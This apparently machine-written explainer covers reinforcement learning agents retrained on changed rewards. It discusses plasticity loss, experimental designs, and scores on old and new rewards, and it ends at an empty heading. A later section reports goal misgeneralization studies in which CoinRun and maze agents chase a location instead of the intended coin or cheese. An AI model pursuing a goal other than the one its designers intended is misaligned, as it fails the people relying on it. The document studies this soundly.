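# Retraining plasticity-impaired reinforcement learning agents on changed rewards

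## What is being tested when a trained agent gets a new reward

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program called the agent acts in an environment (a game, a maze, a simulated robot body), receives a number called the reward after each action, and adjusts itself to collect more reward over time. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. Sometimes a designer changes the reward after the agent has trained for a long time, so that one outcome stops earning reward and a different one starts. The agent may then adapt slowly, perhaps more slowly than an untrained agent would learn the same task.

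That slowness has two possible explanations. The agent may still be doing what the old reward taught it, or it may have dropped the old behavior and be learning the new one badly. The second could happen because its network has become worse at learning in general, which researchers call loss of plasticity.

### Agents, policies and stored experience

At each step the agent observes the state of the environment and picks an action. Its policy is the rule for picking: for every state, a probability for each available action. Training searches for a policy with a high expected return, which is the sum of future rewards with distant ones counted for less:

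G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Many agents also learn a value function, which estimates the return to expect from a state or from a particular action in that state. They improve the estimate by moving it toward a target, which is the reward received plus γ times the agent's estimate for the next state. Because the target includes the reward, a new reward changes the values the network must learn to predict for states it has already been trained on.

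An agent learns the reward for an action only by taking it, so it has to explore, which means sometimes trying actions it does not currently rate best.

Agents differ in which experience they learn from. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abbas, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes DQN (deep Q-network) as repeating three steps. The agent selects an action by an exploratory rule, usually taking the action with the highest estimated value and occasionally a random one. It stores the resulting transition in a replay buffer, then updates the network on a batch of past transitions drawn from that buffer. SAC (soft actor-critic), a common choice for simulated robots, also learns from a replay buffer but trains a separate policy network alongside its value networks. Each stored transition includes the reward given at the time, and in Atari experiments the buffer typically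 holds a million frames.

PPO (proximal policy optimization) has no such long memory because it is an on-policy method, which trains on data its current policy has just collected. It also limits how far one update can move that policy.

### Blue objects, then red ones

Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents in small mazes. The agent starts in the center and has 100 steps to pick up blue jewels, worth +1 each, while avoiding red jewels, worth −1 each. The positions of the walls and jewels vary between mazes.

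In a simplified version, blue objects give a reward of +1 and red ones give nothing. An agent trains on it for several million steps and becomes good at it. The designer then swaps the rewards, so that red objects give +1 and blue ones give nothing. This is a reward change in the strict sense, because the walls, the objects, the way the agent moves and the image it receives all stay the same.

For comparison, the designer also trains a fresh agent, a newly initialized one of the same design that only ever sees the red reward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it collects ten red objects per episode after two million steps. The designer would compare this with the number the old agent collects per episode two million steps after the switch.

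If the retrained agent still picks up nine blue objects and almost no red ones, that is persistence. If it wanders about and picks up one or two of each, having lost the old skill without learning a good new one, that is poor fit. If it collects ten red objects, perhaps after doing badly right after the switch, that is full recovery. It could even get there sooner than the fresh agent, since it can already get around walls.

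A plot of only the new reward cannot distinguish persistence from poor fit, because an agent with either problem gets almost none of that reward. One agent can also show both in turn, chasing blue for half a million steps and then behaving aimlessly.

### What loss of plasticity means

Loss of plasticity is a trained network's reduced ability to learn from new data or targets, compared with a freshly initialized network of the same design. Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), in *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, turn this into a subtraction. Take a network that has trained on a series of tasks, train it on one more task, and measure the error that remains. Do the same with a randomly initialized network, the same optimizer and the same training budget. Then

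loss of plasticity = remaining error from the old weights − remaining error from fresh weights.

The number is positive if the earlier training did harm and negative if it helped. The result depends on the retraining budget, because a network that looks impaired after brief retraining may catch up after more. The definition also counts only the last task, so it doesn't measure whether the network can still do earlier ones.

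Researchers observed this effect before it had a name. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, trace it to psychology papers of the early 2000s, in which small networks learned late-added examples less well than early ones. Ash and Adams brought it into modern deep learning in 2020, when they found that a network pretrained on part of a dataset could perform worse than one trained on the whole dataset from the start. *A study on the plasticity of neural networks* (2021) extended their experiments to several stages of pretraining.

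Reinforcement learning researchers then introduced two more terms. Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, used "capacity loss" for a network's declining ability to fit new targets after training on a long sequence of earlier ones. They tested networks saved at various points in Atari agents' training and found that, in most games, later networks were modestly worse at fitting random targets. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used "primacy bias" for a tendency to overfit early experience and learn less from later experience. In their most extreme test, they updated a SAC agent 100,000 times on its first 100 transitions and then let it train normally, but it had still not recovered after almost a million new transitions.

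"Loss of plasticity" has since become the usual umbrella term, helped by *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) in *Nature*. In one of its experiments, a PPO agent controlled a simulated ant-like robot whose task and physics never changed. Its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant was failing in every episode. A network can deteriorate without any outside change because the agent's changing policy keeps changing the data it learns from. An agent that has trained for a very long time on blue objects may therefore be impaired before its reward changes.

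Plasticity loss takes two forms. In one, the network cannot fit the new targets, and its error stays high even on the data it trains on. Lyle, Rowland and Dabney produced this by training networks on images of handwritten digits with 30 random target functions in succession. Each target had the same fixed training budget, and the final error gradually rose from one target to the next. The error rose most in small networks. Networks with very many parameters for the size of the task improved, so a given agent may not have the problem.

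In the other form, the network fits its training data but generalizes badly to new inputs. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Slow and Steady Wins the Race*, trained image classifiers first on small or partly mislabeled datasets and then on the full, correct ones. The classifiers reached near-perfect training accuracy, much like fresh networks, but scored lower than fresh networks on test images. Several methods designed to keep networks trainable, including one that resets inactive units, sped up the fitting but did not improve the test scores. These results show that a network can generalize worse even when it can still fit its training data, but the experiments involved no agent or reward, so they don't show which form an agent will have.

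In the maze example, an agent with the fitting problem would fail to collect red objects even in the mazes where it practices, while an agent with the generalization problem would fail only in new mazes. Juliani and Ash scored agents on both kinds of maze, and their results distinguish the two problems. Layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network, restored performance on the training mazes but had inconsistent effects on new ones. The terminology is not quite settled. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (Lyle, Sokar and colleagues, 2025) uses "primacy bias" specifically for the generalization problem, which is narrower than the original meaning.

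### Why this is different from forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting occurs when learning a new task ruins a network's performance on an earlier one. In *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023) distinguish this from plasticity loss, in which a trained network does worse on later tasks than a randomly initialized one would.

To test the maze agent for forgetting, the designer would bring back the blue reward and measure how well the agent still performs. After a deliberate reward change, though, some forgetting is desirable, because the designer wants the agent to collect red objects well and stop pursuing blue ones. Persistence of the old behavior is closer to the opposite of forgetting.

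Forgetting and loss of plasticity can occur together. Abbas and colleagues suspect that both occurred when they trained Rainbow, a heavily tuned descendant of DQN, on five Atari games in rotation, 20 million frames at a time, without resetting anything in between. When Rainbow returned to a game, it had to learn it again, which suggests forgetting. It also learned more slowly than on its first visit and usually ended with a lower score, which suggests lost plasticity.

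Slow adaptation does not require a damaged network either. Anand and Precup (2023), in *Prediction and Control in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, point out that even an agent that stores its values in a table has to choose between keeping old estimates and overwriting them. If it overwrites them, it must learn each new task from scratch, which can take a lot of data. A table has no units that could stop responding, so slow adaptation after a switch is, by itself, weak evidence that anything is wrong with an agent's network.

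### Three places where the past can persist

The policy may assign such a high probability to pursuing blue objects that the agent rarely touches a red one and has little chance to learn that red is now rewarded. The replay buffer, if the agent has one, may still contain millions of steps in which blue was rewarded, and the agent keeps training on them. The network's weights may have reached a state in which even good new data no longer produces much useful learning.

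The survey defines loss of plasticity as the difference between an old and a fresh network given the same data, so only the trouble in the weights counts. Juliani and Ash use the term more broadly, for any shortfall of an agent trained on one distribution and then another, compared with an agent trained on the second alone. By that standard, an agent that keeps chasing blue objects has lost plasticity even if its network is unimpaired and would learn about red objects as soon as it encountered them. The narrow meaning is more useful for judging a reward-change experiment, because the broad one merges the two readings that the experiment is supposed to distinguish.

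The narrow meaning is harder to test because an agent's behavior determines its data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection* (2023) notes that an agent may fail because it has lost plasticity or because it cannot explore. Nikishin and colleagues distinguished between these causes by giving a failing SAC agent's replay buffer to a newly initialized agent. The new agent learned quickly, so the data were good enough and the fault lay in the old agent's networks. But the reward never changed in their experiment. After a switch from blue to red, the inherited buffer would be full of wrong rewards, which would need to be corrected before running the same test.

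The policy and the network may not be fully separable. In *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) studied PPO agents that choose actions from a bell-shaped distribution and found that its width significantly affects how much plasticity the agent loses.

### What published experiments actually change

Most plasticity studies change the game, the physics or the observations, and few change only the reward. When Abbas and colleagues switch from one Atari game to another, the images, the dynamics and the scale of the reward all change at once. In one experiment in their *Nature* paper, Dohare and colleagues change the friction between the ant's feet and the floor every 2 million steps but keep rewarding forward movement. Juliani and Ash shuffle the pixels or supply new mazes but always reward blue. *Plasticine* (2025),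 a benchmark suite for plasticity research, gives agents new visual features within a task or moves them to entirely different tasks. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (Bordne and Biedenkapp, 2026) adds noise to SAC agents' observations and actions.

The studies that do change only the reward mostly have other aims. One of Anand and Precup's tasks is a five-by-five grid with a goal in each corner, where the goals' rewards change while movement stays the same. They test a way of combining slow and fast value estimates, and in these experiments the agent is told when the task has changed. *Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026) uses a task very close to the blue and red example, called ChooseBox, in which the agent must pick up one of two boxes and the correct box occasionally switches without any signal. The paper tests a method that lets old value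 estimates fade.

*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) compares reward changes with other kinds of change. When the reward's sign was reversed, all three agents ended with scores close to 1, the best possible. One of them, a conventional on-policy agent called A2C, reached only 0.326 when the observations were reversed instead. In that comparison, the reward change was easier to adapt to. But the environments are deliberately tiny, and a good final score doesn't show how long the agent took to reach it.

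It is unclear how far results from shuffled pixels and altered friction carry over to a changed reward. A new reward changes what the network should predict from its inputs, but leaves the inputs the same at least until the agent starts behaving differently. Klein and colleagues report a disagreement about this kind of change. One side holds that it has more to do with forgetting than with plasticity, since in theory the network needs to adjust only its output layer. But Lyle, Zheng and colleagues state that plasticity loss occurs most robustly when the relation between inputs and targets changes and the network has to overwrite its earlier predictions.

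The output-layer argument has some appeal for the maze, where knowing the positions of walls and objects is as useful after the switch as before. But it requires the trained network to still represent red objects in enough detail to attach a new value to them, which may not be the case. Lyle, Rowland and Dabney suggest that training makes a network's representations of inputs with similar targets more alike, which could make it harder for the network to distinguish states whose values later diverge. If red objects gave no reward for millions of steps, training would do little to keep their representations distinct from those of the floor.

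## Choosing how to change the reward

Any change of reward keeps some of the agent's earlier learning useful and makes the rest useless or harmful. Changes also differ in how well the agent's old policy and a random policy score under the new reward. A designer can often calculate both scores before training anything. Without them, it is hard to tell whether an agent's score after the change is good or bad.

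### Moving the reward to another place

Suppose an agent has learned to reach a goal in the northeast corner of a maze, and the designer moves the goal to the southwest corner. The agent's knowledge of walls and movement still applies, but its value estimates are wrong almost everywhere because they are higher closer to the old goal.

An agent that keeps walking northeast is persisting in its old behavior, but an agent that has stopped going to the old corner may still not have found the new one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection* describes this exploration problem, which is worst when the goal gives reward only on arrival. Logging visits to the new location helps identify it. If the agent has reached the new goal hundreds of times and still doesn't go back, the problem is something other than exploration.

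The designer should also check that the new goal isn't on the old policy's route to the old goal. If it is, the old policy will collect the new reward without relearning.

### Swapping which objects pay

In the blue and red maze, the agent is still skilled at reaching objects after the swap. It also passes red objects constantly, so it has to search less than an agent whose goal has moved across the map.

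*A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) distinguishes between virtual and real drift. In its example, a robot earns +10 for touching a certain object. Adding an unfamiliar object that the robot should leave alone causes virtual drift, because the right response to the original object stays the same. Punishing the robot for touching the original object causes real drift, because the right action for the same observation changes, as it does for both colors in a color swap.

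Slow recovery after a swap could mean that the agent still prefers blue or that its network no longer represents red objects distinctly. The reward for blue after the swap also matters. If it is zero, an agent that grabs every object it passes loses only time, so the old habit can persist. A one-point penalty for each blue object gives the agent a direct signal against the habit.

### Reversing the sign

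Multiplying every reward by −1 makes previously good outcomes bad, but the best behavior under the negated reward need not be the opposite of the old best behavior. Negation is therefore not the purest test of whether an agent has stopped pursuing its old objective.

Reversing the sign of every reward can leave the best first choice unchanged. For example, an agent might make two choices in a row, where going left leads to a choice between rewards of 10 and 0, and going right leads to a choice between 6 and 5. Under the original reward, the agent should go left, because it can then get 10 instead of 6. After the reversal, left offers −10 or 0 and right offers −6 or −5. The agent should still go left, because the best it can get is 0 on the left and −5 on the right.

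| First move | Best value, old reward | Old value with its sign flipped | Best value, negated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| Right | 6 | −6 | −5 |

Going left after the reversal is therefore not evidence that an agent still pursues the old reward. Only the second choice can reveal this, because an agent that does will take the option whose reward changed from 10 to −10.

In general, the optimal values for the negated reward are not the negated optimal values. Write G for the return under the old reward. Then

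best achievable value of −G = −(lowest achievable value of G).

The trained agent has estimated the highest achievable G. Its training did little to make it estimate the lowest, so flipping the sign of the network's output would not give correct estimates.

Reversing the reward exactly flips the sign of a fixed policy's value, which can lead an agent to change its first move and later change it back. Right after the reversal, the old policy is worth −10 on the left and −6 on the right, so an agent that uses those estimates to improve its policy switches to the right. It also learns the better second choice on each side. Once it re-estimates the first move with those choices, left is worth 0 and right −5, so it switches back to the left. An observer who scored only the first move would conclude that the agent had adapted when it was only halfway there, and that it was persisting in its old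 behavior once it had finished adapting.

The effect of reversing the reward's sign depends on the original reward. In the jewel mazes where a blue jewel is worth +1 and a red jewel −1, a reversal is the same as swapping the colors. In the simplified maze, where a red jewel is worth 0, a reversal makes a blue jewel worth −1 and leaves red at 0. The best possible score is then 0, which an agent can get by standing still, so an agent that has fit the new reward poorly could appear to succeed.

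Catch, the small game in Luo's experiments, has the same weakness. A ball falls down a grid, and the agent moves a paddle along the bottom row, for a return of +1 if it catches the ball and −1 if it misses. When the ball is at the top, a good player can secure about +1 under either sign of the reward, because there is time to get under the ball or out of its way, but negating the old value would give −1. Missing is also much easier than catching. Luo gives the average return of random play as −0.75, so after a reversal random play would earn +0.75 out of a possible 1.

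### Rescaling the reward or adding noise

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the ranking of all policies unchanged. The agent has nothing to unlearn, and persistence is impossible by definition, since behavior that scores well on the old reward scores well on the new one. (Adding a constant to every step is different. If the agent can influence when an episode ends, a bonus per step pays it to linger.)

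Rescaling still disturbs the learner, because the value network's predictions are suddenly wrong by a constant factor and the size of the updates changes too. So if performance drops and recovers slowly, the cause is numerical and may or may not be related to the agent's history. Luo trained A2C on Catch from scratch with three reward multipliers, using 12 seeds (independent runs) for each. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is perfect play, A2C scored 0.993 with the normal reward, 0.008 with rewards a thousandth of the size, and 0.002 with rewards a thousand times larger. Adding PopArt, a method that normalizes the value targets, raised the score with the large rewards to 0.996 but did not help with the small ones. Earlier training can't explain these failures, since the agents had none. A designer who multiplied a trained A2C agent's reward by a thousand and saw it fail could easily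 blame lost plasticity, unless a fresh agent had also failed at that scale.

Noise that averages to zero and doesn't depend on what the agent does also leaves the best policy unchanged. It makes each reward less informative, so both old and fresh agents need more experience. Noise before the change could also affect how fast the agent learns afterward. In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026), copies of a language model trained on rewards unrelated to their answers later learned about as fast as copies with no reward training, while copies whose rewards depended on their answers became faster learners. If agents in games behave the same way, which nobody has shown, a noisy old reward would deprive them of this speedup more than it would damage their ability to learn.

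Neither change can show whether an agent has stopped pursuing an objective. Both are useful as controls because they change the values but not the optimal behavior.

### Reversing the paid direction of movement

With simulated robots, the designer can also reward running forward and then switch to rewarding running backward. *Reward Inflation* (2026) does this with HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The robot's body and physics stay the same, so what it has learned about balance and about how its joints respond should carry over, but its gait may not. A body that isn't symmetric from front to back needs a different movement to run backward, which may be harder or easier to learn, so the fresh agent has to train on the backward task too.

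The scores are easier to interpret here than after a color swap. A robot that still runs forward earns a large negative reward, one that flails on the spot earns about zero, and one that has learned the new gait earns a large positive reward. A plot of the new reward alone is therefore enough to distinguish persistence from poor fit. The agent also gets useful feedback immediately, since just slowing down improves its score.

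If the reward includes a penalty for effort, the designer should reverse only the movement term. Negating the whole reward would turn the effort penalty into a bonus for wasting energy.

Reversing the rewarded direction of movement also changes the network's inputs once the robot starts moving backward, so it becomes less of a pure reward change as learning proceeds. Slow recovery could therefore mean that the old gait persists, or that the network performs poorly in body positions that were rare in earlier training.

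### Four kinds of change on one small game

Luo comes closest to a side-by-side comparison, though only two of its four changes alter the reward. Agents trained on an 8×8 grid for 1,500 rounds of learning, or 87,000 interactions with the game, and then for another 87,000 interactions after one change. Action reversal swaps the effects of the controls, observation reversal mirrors the columns of the image, reward relocation moves the reward, and sign reversal negates it.

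The main subject is Disco103, a learning rule found by automated search that keeps an internal memory between updates. The table below compares it with a conventional agent in each condition. The average covers the whole period after the reward change, so an agent that learns slowly has a low average even if it performs well by the end.

| Change | Agent | Seeds | Average score after change | Final score |
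|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions reversed | Disco103 | 18 | 0.563 | 0.965 |
| Actions reversed | DQN | 18 | 0.049 | 0.351 |
| Reward relocated | Disco103 | 18 | 0.523 | 1.000 |
| Reward relocated | DQN | 18 | 0.050 | 0.526 |
| Observations mirrored | Disco103 | 12 | 0.626 | 0.992 |
| Observations mirrored | A2C | 12 | 0.243 | 0.326 |
| Reward sign reversed | Disco103 | 12 | 0.709 | 1.000 |
| Reward sign reversed | A2C | 12 | 0.897 | 0.998 |

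A version of Disco103 whose internal memory Luo froze 500 rounds before the change scored close to the ordinary version in every condition.

A2C had learned the game before the change, scoring 0.990. It recovered best from the sign reversal and hardly at all from the mirrored image, so a single test would give a misleading idea of how adaptable it is.

The relocation results suggest that adapting to a changed reward is not always easy. Disco103 ended with a perfect score, but its average over the period was the lowest of its four averages. All 18 runs reached a score of 0.8, after about 44,000 interactions on average, half as long as they had trained before the change. In separate runs on ordinary Catch, newly initialized Disco103 agents needed about 22,000 interactions to reach a threshold based on reward per step. Retraining may therefore have taken longer than starting over, but the two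 thresholds use different measures, and the new agents were learning the original reward.

DQN did much worse, partly because it kept training on stored experience from before the change. Emptying the replay buffer when the reward changed raised its final score after relocation from 0.526 to 0.788. With no change, DQN finished at about 0.93.

On a larger 16×16 grid, Disco103 ended at 0.947 after relocation. A version without its auxiliary losses, which are extra prediction tasks that train the network alongside the main one, reached only 0.528. The same version scored just 0.221 when nothing changed, so it had never learned the larger game properly. An experiment on persistence needs an agent that was good at the old task, so the 0.528 score does not show a failure to adapt.

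The near-perfect final scores after sign reversal are weak evidence of learning, because missing the ball is so easy. The paper lists one pair of reference returns for Catch. If Luo kept them after the reversal, random play would score about 0.86, and an agent that still caught every ball would score about −0.14. A final score near 1 would then be only a little better than random play. The averages are more informative. Disco103's 0.709 is below the level of random play, so for part of the period it must have caught more balls than chance would produce. An agent that had lost its old skill and learned nothing new would have scored higher. If the reference returns were unchanged, Disco103's slowness after the reversal was therefore at least partly due to persistence of its old skill.

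Luo's results come from one preprint on small games, but they show that the type of change can alter how fast an agent recovers, and can reverse which of two agents recovers faster. With 12 or 18 seeds per condition, the largest gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. The results can't show that plasticity loss caused any of the slow recoveries, because Luo did not measure the networks' plasticity before the change on Catch or train fresh agents on the new rewards. The reward also changed at the same point for all the Catch agents, after a very short training run by the field's standards. Luo does not state where the relocated reward goes, so a reader can't calculate what the old policy would have earned there.

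Another experiment reversed the controls in a small version of the Atari game Breakout after 232,000 interactions. Disco103's return was 9.80 before the change and 8.76 at the end, while runs without a change ended at 12.30. Recovery was thus incomplete in a second game too, but again the reward stayed the same.

### Abrupt or gradual change

All of these switches happen in a single step, as they do in most plasticity benchmarks. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) asked whether this abruptness causes some of the plasticity loss. They inserted 50 intermediate steps between each task and the next in standard task sequences, and ran each experiment with five seeds.

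In one sequence of tasks, the images stayed the same and each task assigned them new random labels. Liu and Mou gradually shifted the target for each image from its old label to an even spread over all labels, and then to the new label. Where a task shuffled the pixels, they averaged the old and new images. A more general method mixed examples from both tasks, with the share of new examples rising from 0 to 1.

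With abrupt relabeling, a small network's training accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 100% to the level of guessing after 50 tasks. Blending mostly prevented this, with a minor decline after task 35. Moving to the next task in two steps reduced the drop in accuracy somewhat, while 50 steps kept accuracy near perfect throughout. Gradual change also improved performance on new examples in a text task. Abruptly shuffling pixels did much less harm than abrupt relabeling, lowering test accuracy by about 10 percentage points over 100 tasks.

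Liu and Mou give a geometric explanation. Training settles the weights into a low point of the error surface. An abrupt task change replaces the surface, and the weights may get stuck where the error is high. If the surface shifts only slightly, the weights stay in the same basin and follow its lowest point as it moves. Liu and Mou prove this when each small change is a slight linear distortion of the surface. The proof assumes that the old low point always moves to a corresponding new one, which may not hold for a real change of task or reward.

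Their tests all use supervised learning on images or synthetic text, so none involves reward, and the network's behavior doesn't affect its training data. The relabeling task is the most similar to a reward change, since the inputs stay fixed while the targets change.

Carrying the idea over to rewards is less straightforward than it looks. The obvious blend is

reward during the transition = (1 − α) × old reward + α × new reward,

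with α rising from 0 to 1. In the blue and red maze at α = 0.3, blue pays 0.7 and red pays 0.3. If both are equally easy to reach, the agent should favor blue until α = 0.5 and red afterward, so the best behavior flips at the midpoint even though the reward changes smoothly. The agent does get paid for red long before that, and can discover its value while still living off blue. A gradual swap therefore makes exploration easier, and faster adaptation would not by itself show that the network had kept its plasticity.

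If the new reward is the old one with its sign reversed, blending the two shrinks the reward to zero at the midpoint and then increases it with the opposite sign. During the first half, the reward is only rescaled, so the best policy stays the same. It then changes abruptly at the midpoint, after a stretch with almost no reward to learn from.

A goal that slides across the map avoids this, because the best route changes as the goal moves. *Tracking Drift* (2026) includes such a design in its simplest tasks, where the goal jumps by half a unit of normalized distance, slides the same distance, or oscillates over it. Its robot simulations mostly vary physical properties such as mass, friction and gravity. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) also studies gradual change, but it changes the dynamics and keeps the reward function fixed.

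*Decoupling Task and Behavior* (2026) trains robots on a base reward, then moves to the full reward either instantly or by blending the two linearly or along a smooth curve. The paper hypothesizes that an instant switch causes large shifts in the value estimates and may destabilize the policy, while a very long transition wastes computation. But the base reward is part of the full one, so the robots don't have to abandon an old objective, and the paper suggests that unrelated tasks might need a slower transition.

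The size of a change may matter as well as its speed. In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026), a model car's controller needed about 40,000 steps to adapt from simulation to the real car, but only 10,000 to adapt to a change in one property of that car. The paper leaves reward changes to future work.

For a first experiment, an abrupt switch is easier to interpret because adaptation time has an obvious starting point. If the transition lasts a million steps, an agent could be fully adapted before it ends, and the measured adaptation time would depend on when the designer started measuring. To test gradual change as well, a designer can add a second condition with the same total number of steps and the same final reward, and report adaptation time from both the start and the end of the transition.

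## Scoring the agent on the old and the new reward

In the blue and red maze, the learning curve on the new reward can look the same for an agent that still seeks blue objects and one that wanders aimlessly. Running more seeds would not distinguish them, because they differ in how they respond to blue objects, which don't affect the new reward.

The designer can get the missing information with little extra work by scoring the agent on both rewards. The designer saves a copy of the agent (a checkpoint) at regular intervals, runs each copy with learning switched off, and logs every event that affects either reward. One log is enough to calculate both returns. The old reward is used only for measurement and is never given to the agent.

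### Two scores for every checkpoint

Raw returns are hard to compare, since one reward may be easier to earn than the other. Two ratios put them on a common scale:

N = (new-reward return − random) / (fresh agent − random)

O = (old-reward return − random) / (score before the change − random)

"Random" is the return of a policy that picks its actions at random, measured separately for each reward. An N of 0 means the agent earns no more new reward than random play, and an N of 1 means it earns as much as the fresh agent. An O of 1 means it earns as much old reward as it did just before the change.

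The designer should use the fresh agent's final score as the denominator of N at every checkpoint. Adaptation time is then the number of steps until N reaches a chosen value, such as 0.9. Either ratio becomes unreliable when its denominator is close to zero, which happens to O if the agent never learned the old task well and to N if even the fresh agent can't learn the new one.

The numbers in this table are invented. A random policy collects one blue and one red object per episode. The agent collected 11 blue objects per episode before the change, and the fresh agent eventually collects 11 red ones per episode.

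| Blue per episode | Red per episode | N | O | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.95 | Persistence |
| 2 | 4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | Poor fit |
| 2 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.1 | Recovery |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Collapse |

The persistent agent has kept almost all of its old advantage over random play. The agent with poor fit has stopped collecting blue objects but gained only 30% of what the fresh agent gained. Collapse is the extreme form of poor fit, where nothing useful is left of either skill. Scores can fall below zero. An agent that stands in a corner collects nothing and gets −0.1 on both scales because it is inactive, not because it avoids either color.

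A single checkpoint can mislead, because an agent that will recover fully may also pass through N = 0.3 and O = 0.1. The designer should check the fresh agent's score on the new reward after the same number of steps. If the fresh agent also scored 0.3, the old agent is learning at a normal speed.

Averaging over seeds can mislead as well. If half the runs persist (N = 0.1, O = 0.95) and half recover (N = 0.9, O = 0.1), the averages are about 0.5 for both N and O, which describes none of the runs. Plotting O against N with one line per seed avoids this. The fresh agent's line starts near (0, 0) and moves right. A persistent agent's line stays near the top left, while a line that drops to the bottom left and then moves slowly right indicates poor fit.

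### When both rewards pay for the same behavior

O can be high without any persistence. In the simplified maze, blue objects carry neither reward nor penalty after the swap, so an agent collecting red ones will pick up some blue ones on the way. Suppose the fresh agent collects 11 red and 4 blue objects per episode. Its O is (4 − 1) / (11 − 1) = 0.3, although it has never received a reward for blue.

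A retrained agent with N = 1 and O = 0.3 therefore shows no trace of its past. The designer can correct for this by subtracting the fresh agent's O and rescaling:

corrected O = (O − O of fresh agent) / (1 − O of fresh agent)

This gives 0 for the recovered agent and (0.95 − 0.3) / (1 − 0.3) ≈ 0.93 for a persistent one. The correction is too large for an agent that is still bad at the new task, since such an agent covers less ground and picks up fewer blue objects by accident. A fairer comparison for that agent is a checkpoint of the fresh agent that had a similar N. If the fresh agent's O is close to 1, as it is when the reward has only been rescaled, the formula divides by almost zero and the result is meaningless.

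The opposite problem arises when the new reward is exactly the old one with its sign reversed. Every point gained on one is a point lost on the other, so O adds no information to N. With jewels worth +1 and −1, an agent that grabs ten of each color earns zero under both rewards, just like one that never moves. Only the counts of each color distinguish them, so the designer should keep the counts and not just the returns. (Old and new optimal behavior can also partly coincide after a sign reversal, as in the two-step choice between left and right.)

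### Repeating old actions or pursuing the old objective

A high O shows that the agent's behavior still earns the old reward, but it doesn't show what the agent is responding to. An agent that learned to fetch a blue object from the northeast corner may be heading for the object, heading for the corner, or repeating a memorized series of moves.

In one of Anand and Precup's grids, the agent starts at the bottom left, and two goals at the top right are worth +1 and −1. These values swap every 50 episodes. Most of the route to the top right is correct under both rewards, so repeating it after a swap is not evidence that the agent is still pursuing the old goal.

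To find out what the agent is pursuing, the designer can switch off learning so that the agent's behavior doesn't change during the test, move the formerly rewarded object to places where it has never been, and watch where the agent goes. If the agent follows the object, it is still pursuing the old objective. If it goes to where the object used to be, it is pursuing a location or repeating a route. If it gets stuck or wanders, the test shows only that the agent can't cope with the new layout.

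This kind of test comes from work on agents that learn a different goal from the one their designers intended. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained PPO agents on CoinRun, a game in which the agent gets 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers placed it at random, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the right end. Agents trained in a maze game where the cheese was always in the upper right corner still went to that corner after the cheese was moved.

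Langosco and colleagues call the reward used in training the intended objective. The behavioral objective is the reward that the agent appears to optimize when it acts capably in a changed environment but earns little of the intended reward. Their formal version compares two explanations of the agent's path τ through the environment:

P(τ | some goal) = Σ P(τ | R) × prior(R), summed over reward functions R

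P(τ | no goal) = Σ P(τ | d) × prior(d), summed over arbitrary policies d

If the agent earns little reward and its paths are on average more probable under the first formula, its behavior counts as goal-directed but aimed at the wrong goal. Bayes' rule then ranks the candidate goals by weighting each reward function R by P(τ | R) × prior(R).

The definition assumes that the environment changes while the intended reward stays the same. In a reward-change experiment, the reward changes and the environment stays the same, but the idea still applies. The new reward is the intended objective, and the designer asks whether the old reward explains the agent's behavior better than the alternatives do.

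Several objectives may explain the same behavior. The CoinRun agents could have been running to the right or toward the tall wall at the end of the level, and only further experiments favored the first explanation. The formulas don't remove this ambiguity, because the answer depends on which reward functions the designer considers and how probable they seem beforehand. One natural way to define P(τ | R) is to train an agent on each possible R and see what it does, but this is intractable in practice. Langosco and colleagues calculated the probabilities explicitly only for a small grid world.

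A behavioral objective also describes what the policy does, which may not match the agent's value estimates. In CoinRun, the value estimates had learned to favor a location, while the policy had learned to move right. Retraining could change the policy before the value estimates, or the reverse.

Their experiments also suggest ways to control for an agent bumping into an object it ignores. They worked out how often a policy would hit the coin if the coin were invisible. Even the agents that had only seen the coin at the end missed it less often than a policy that couldn't see it would, so it must have influenced them slightly. In the blue and red maze, the designer can remove the blue object and count how often the agent crosses the spot where it would have been.

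The agent may also be following only one feature of the object. When agents trained on a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, they chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. If a designer moves a blue jewel and the agent follows it, the designer still doesn't know whether the agent would also follow a blue ball.

The number of test positions matters too. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tested each maze agent on 122 mazes that differed only in where the cheese was. Some agents reached the cheese in most positions but failed in others. With only three or four test positions, a designer could easily include one where the agent fails, or miss all of them.

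The designer should also run the test just before the reward change, and on the fresh agent. If the old agent never followed the blue object before the change, not following it afterward does not mean that retraining worked.

### Value estimates and item counts after repeated swaps

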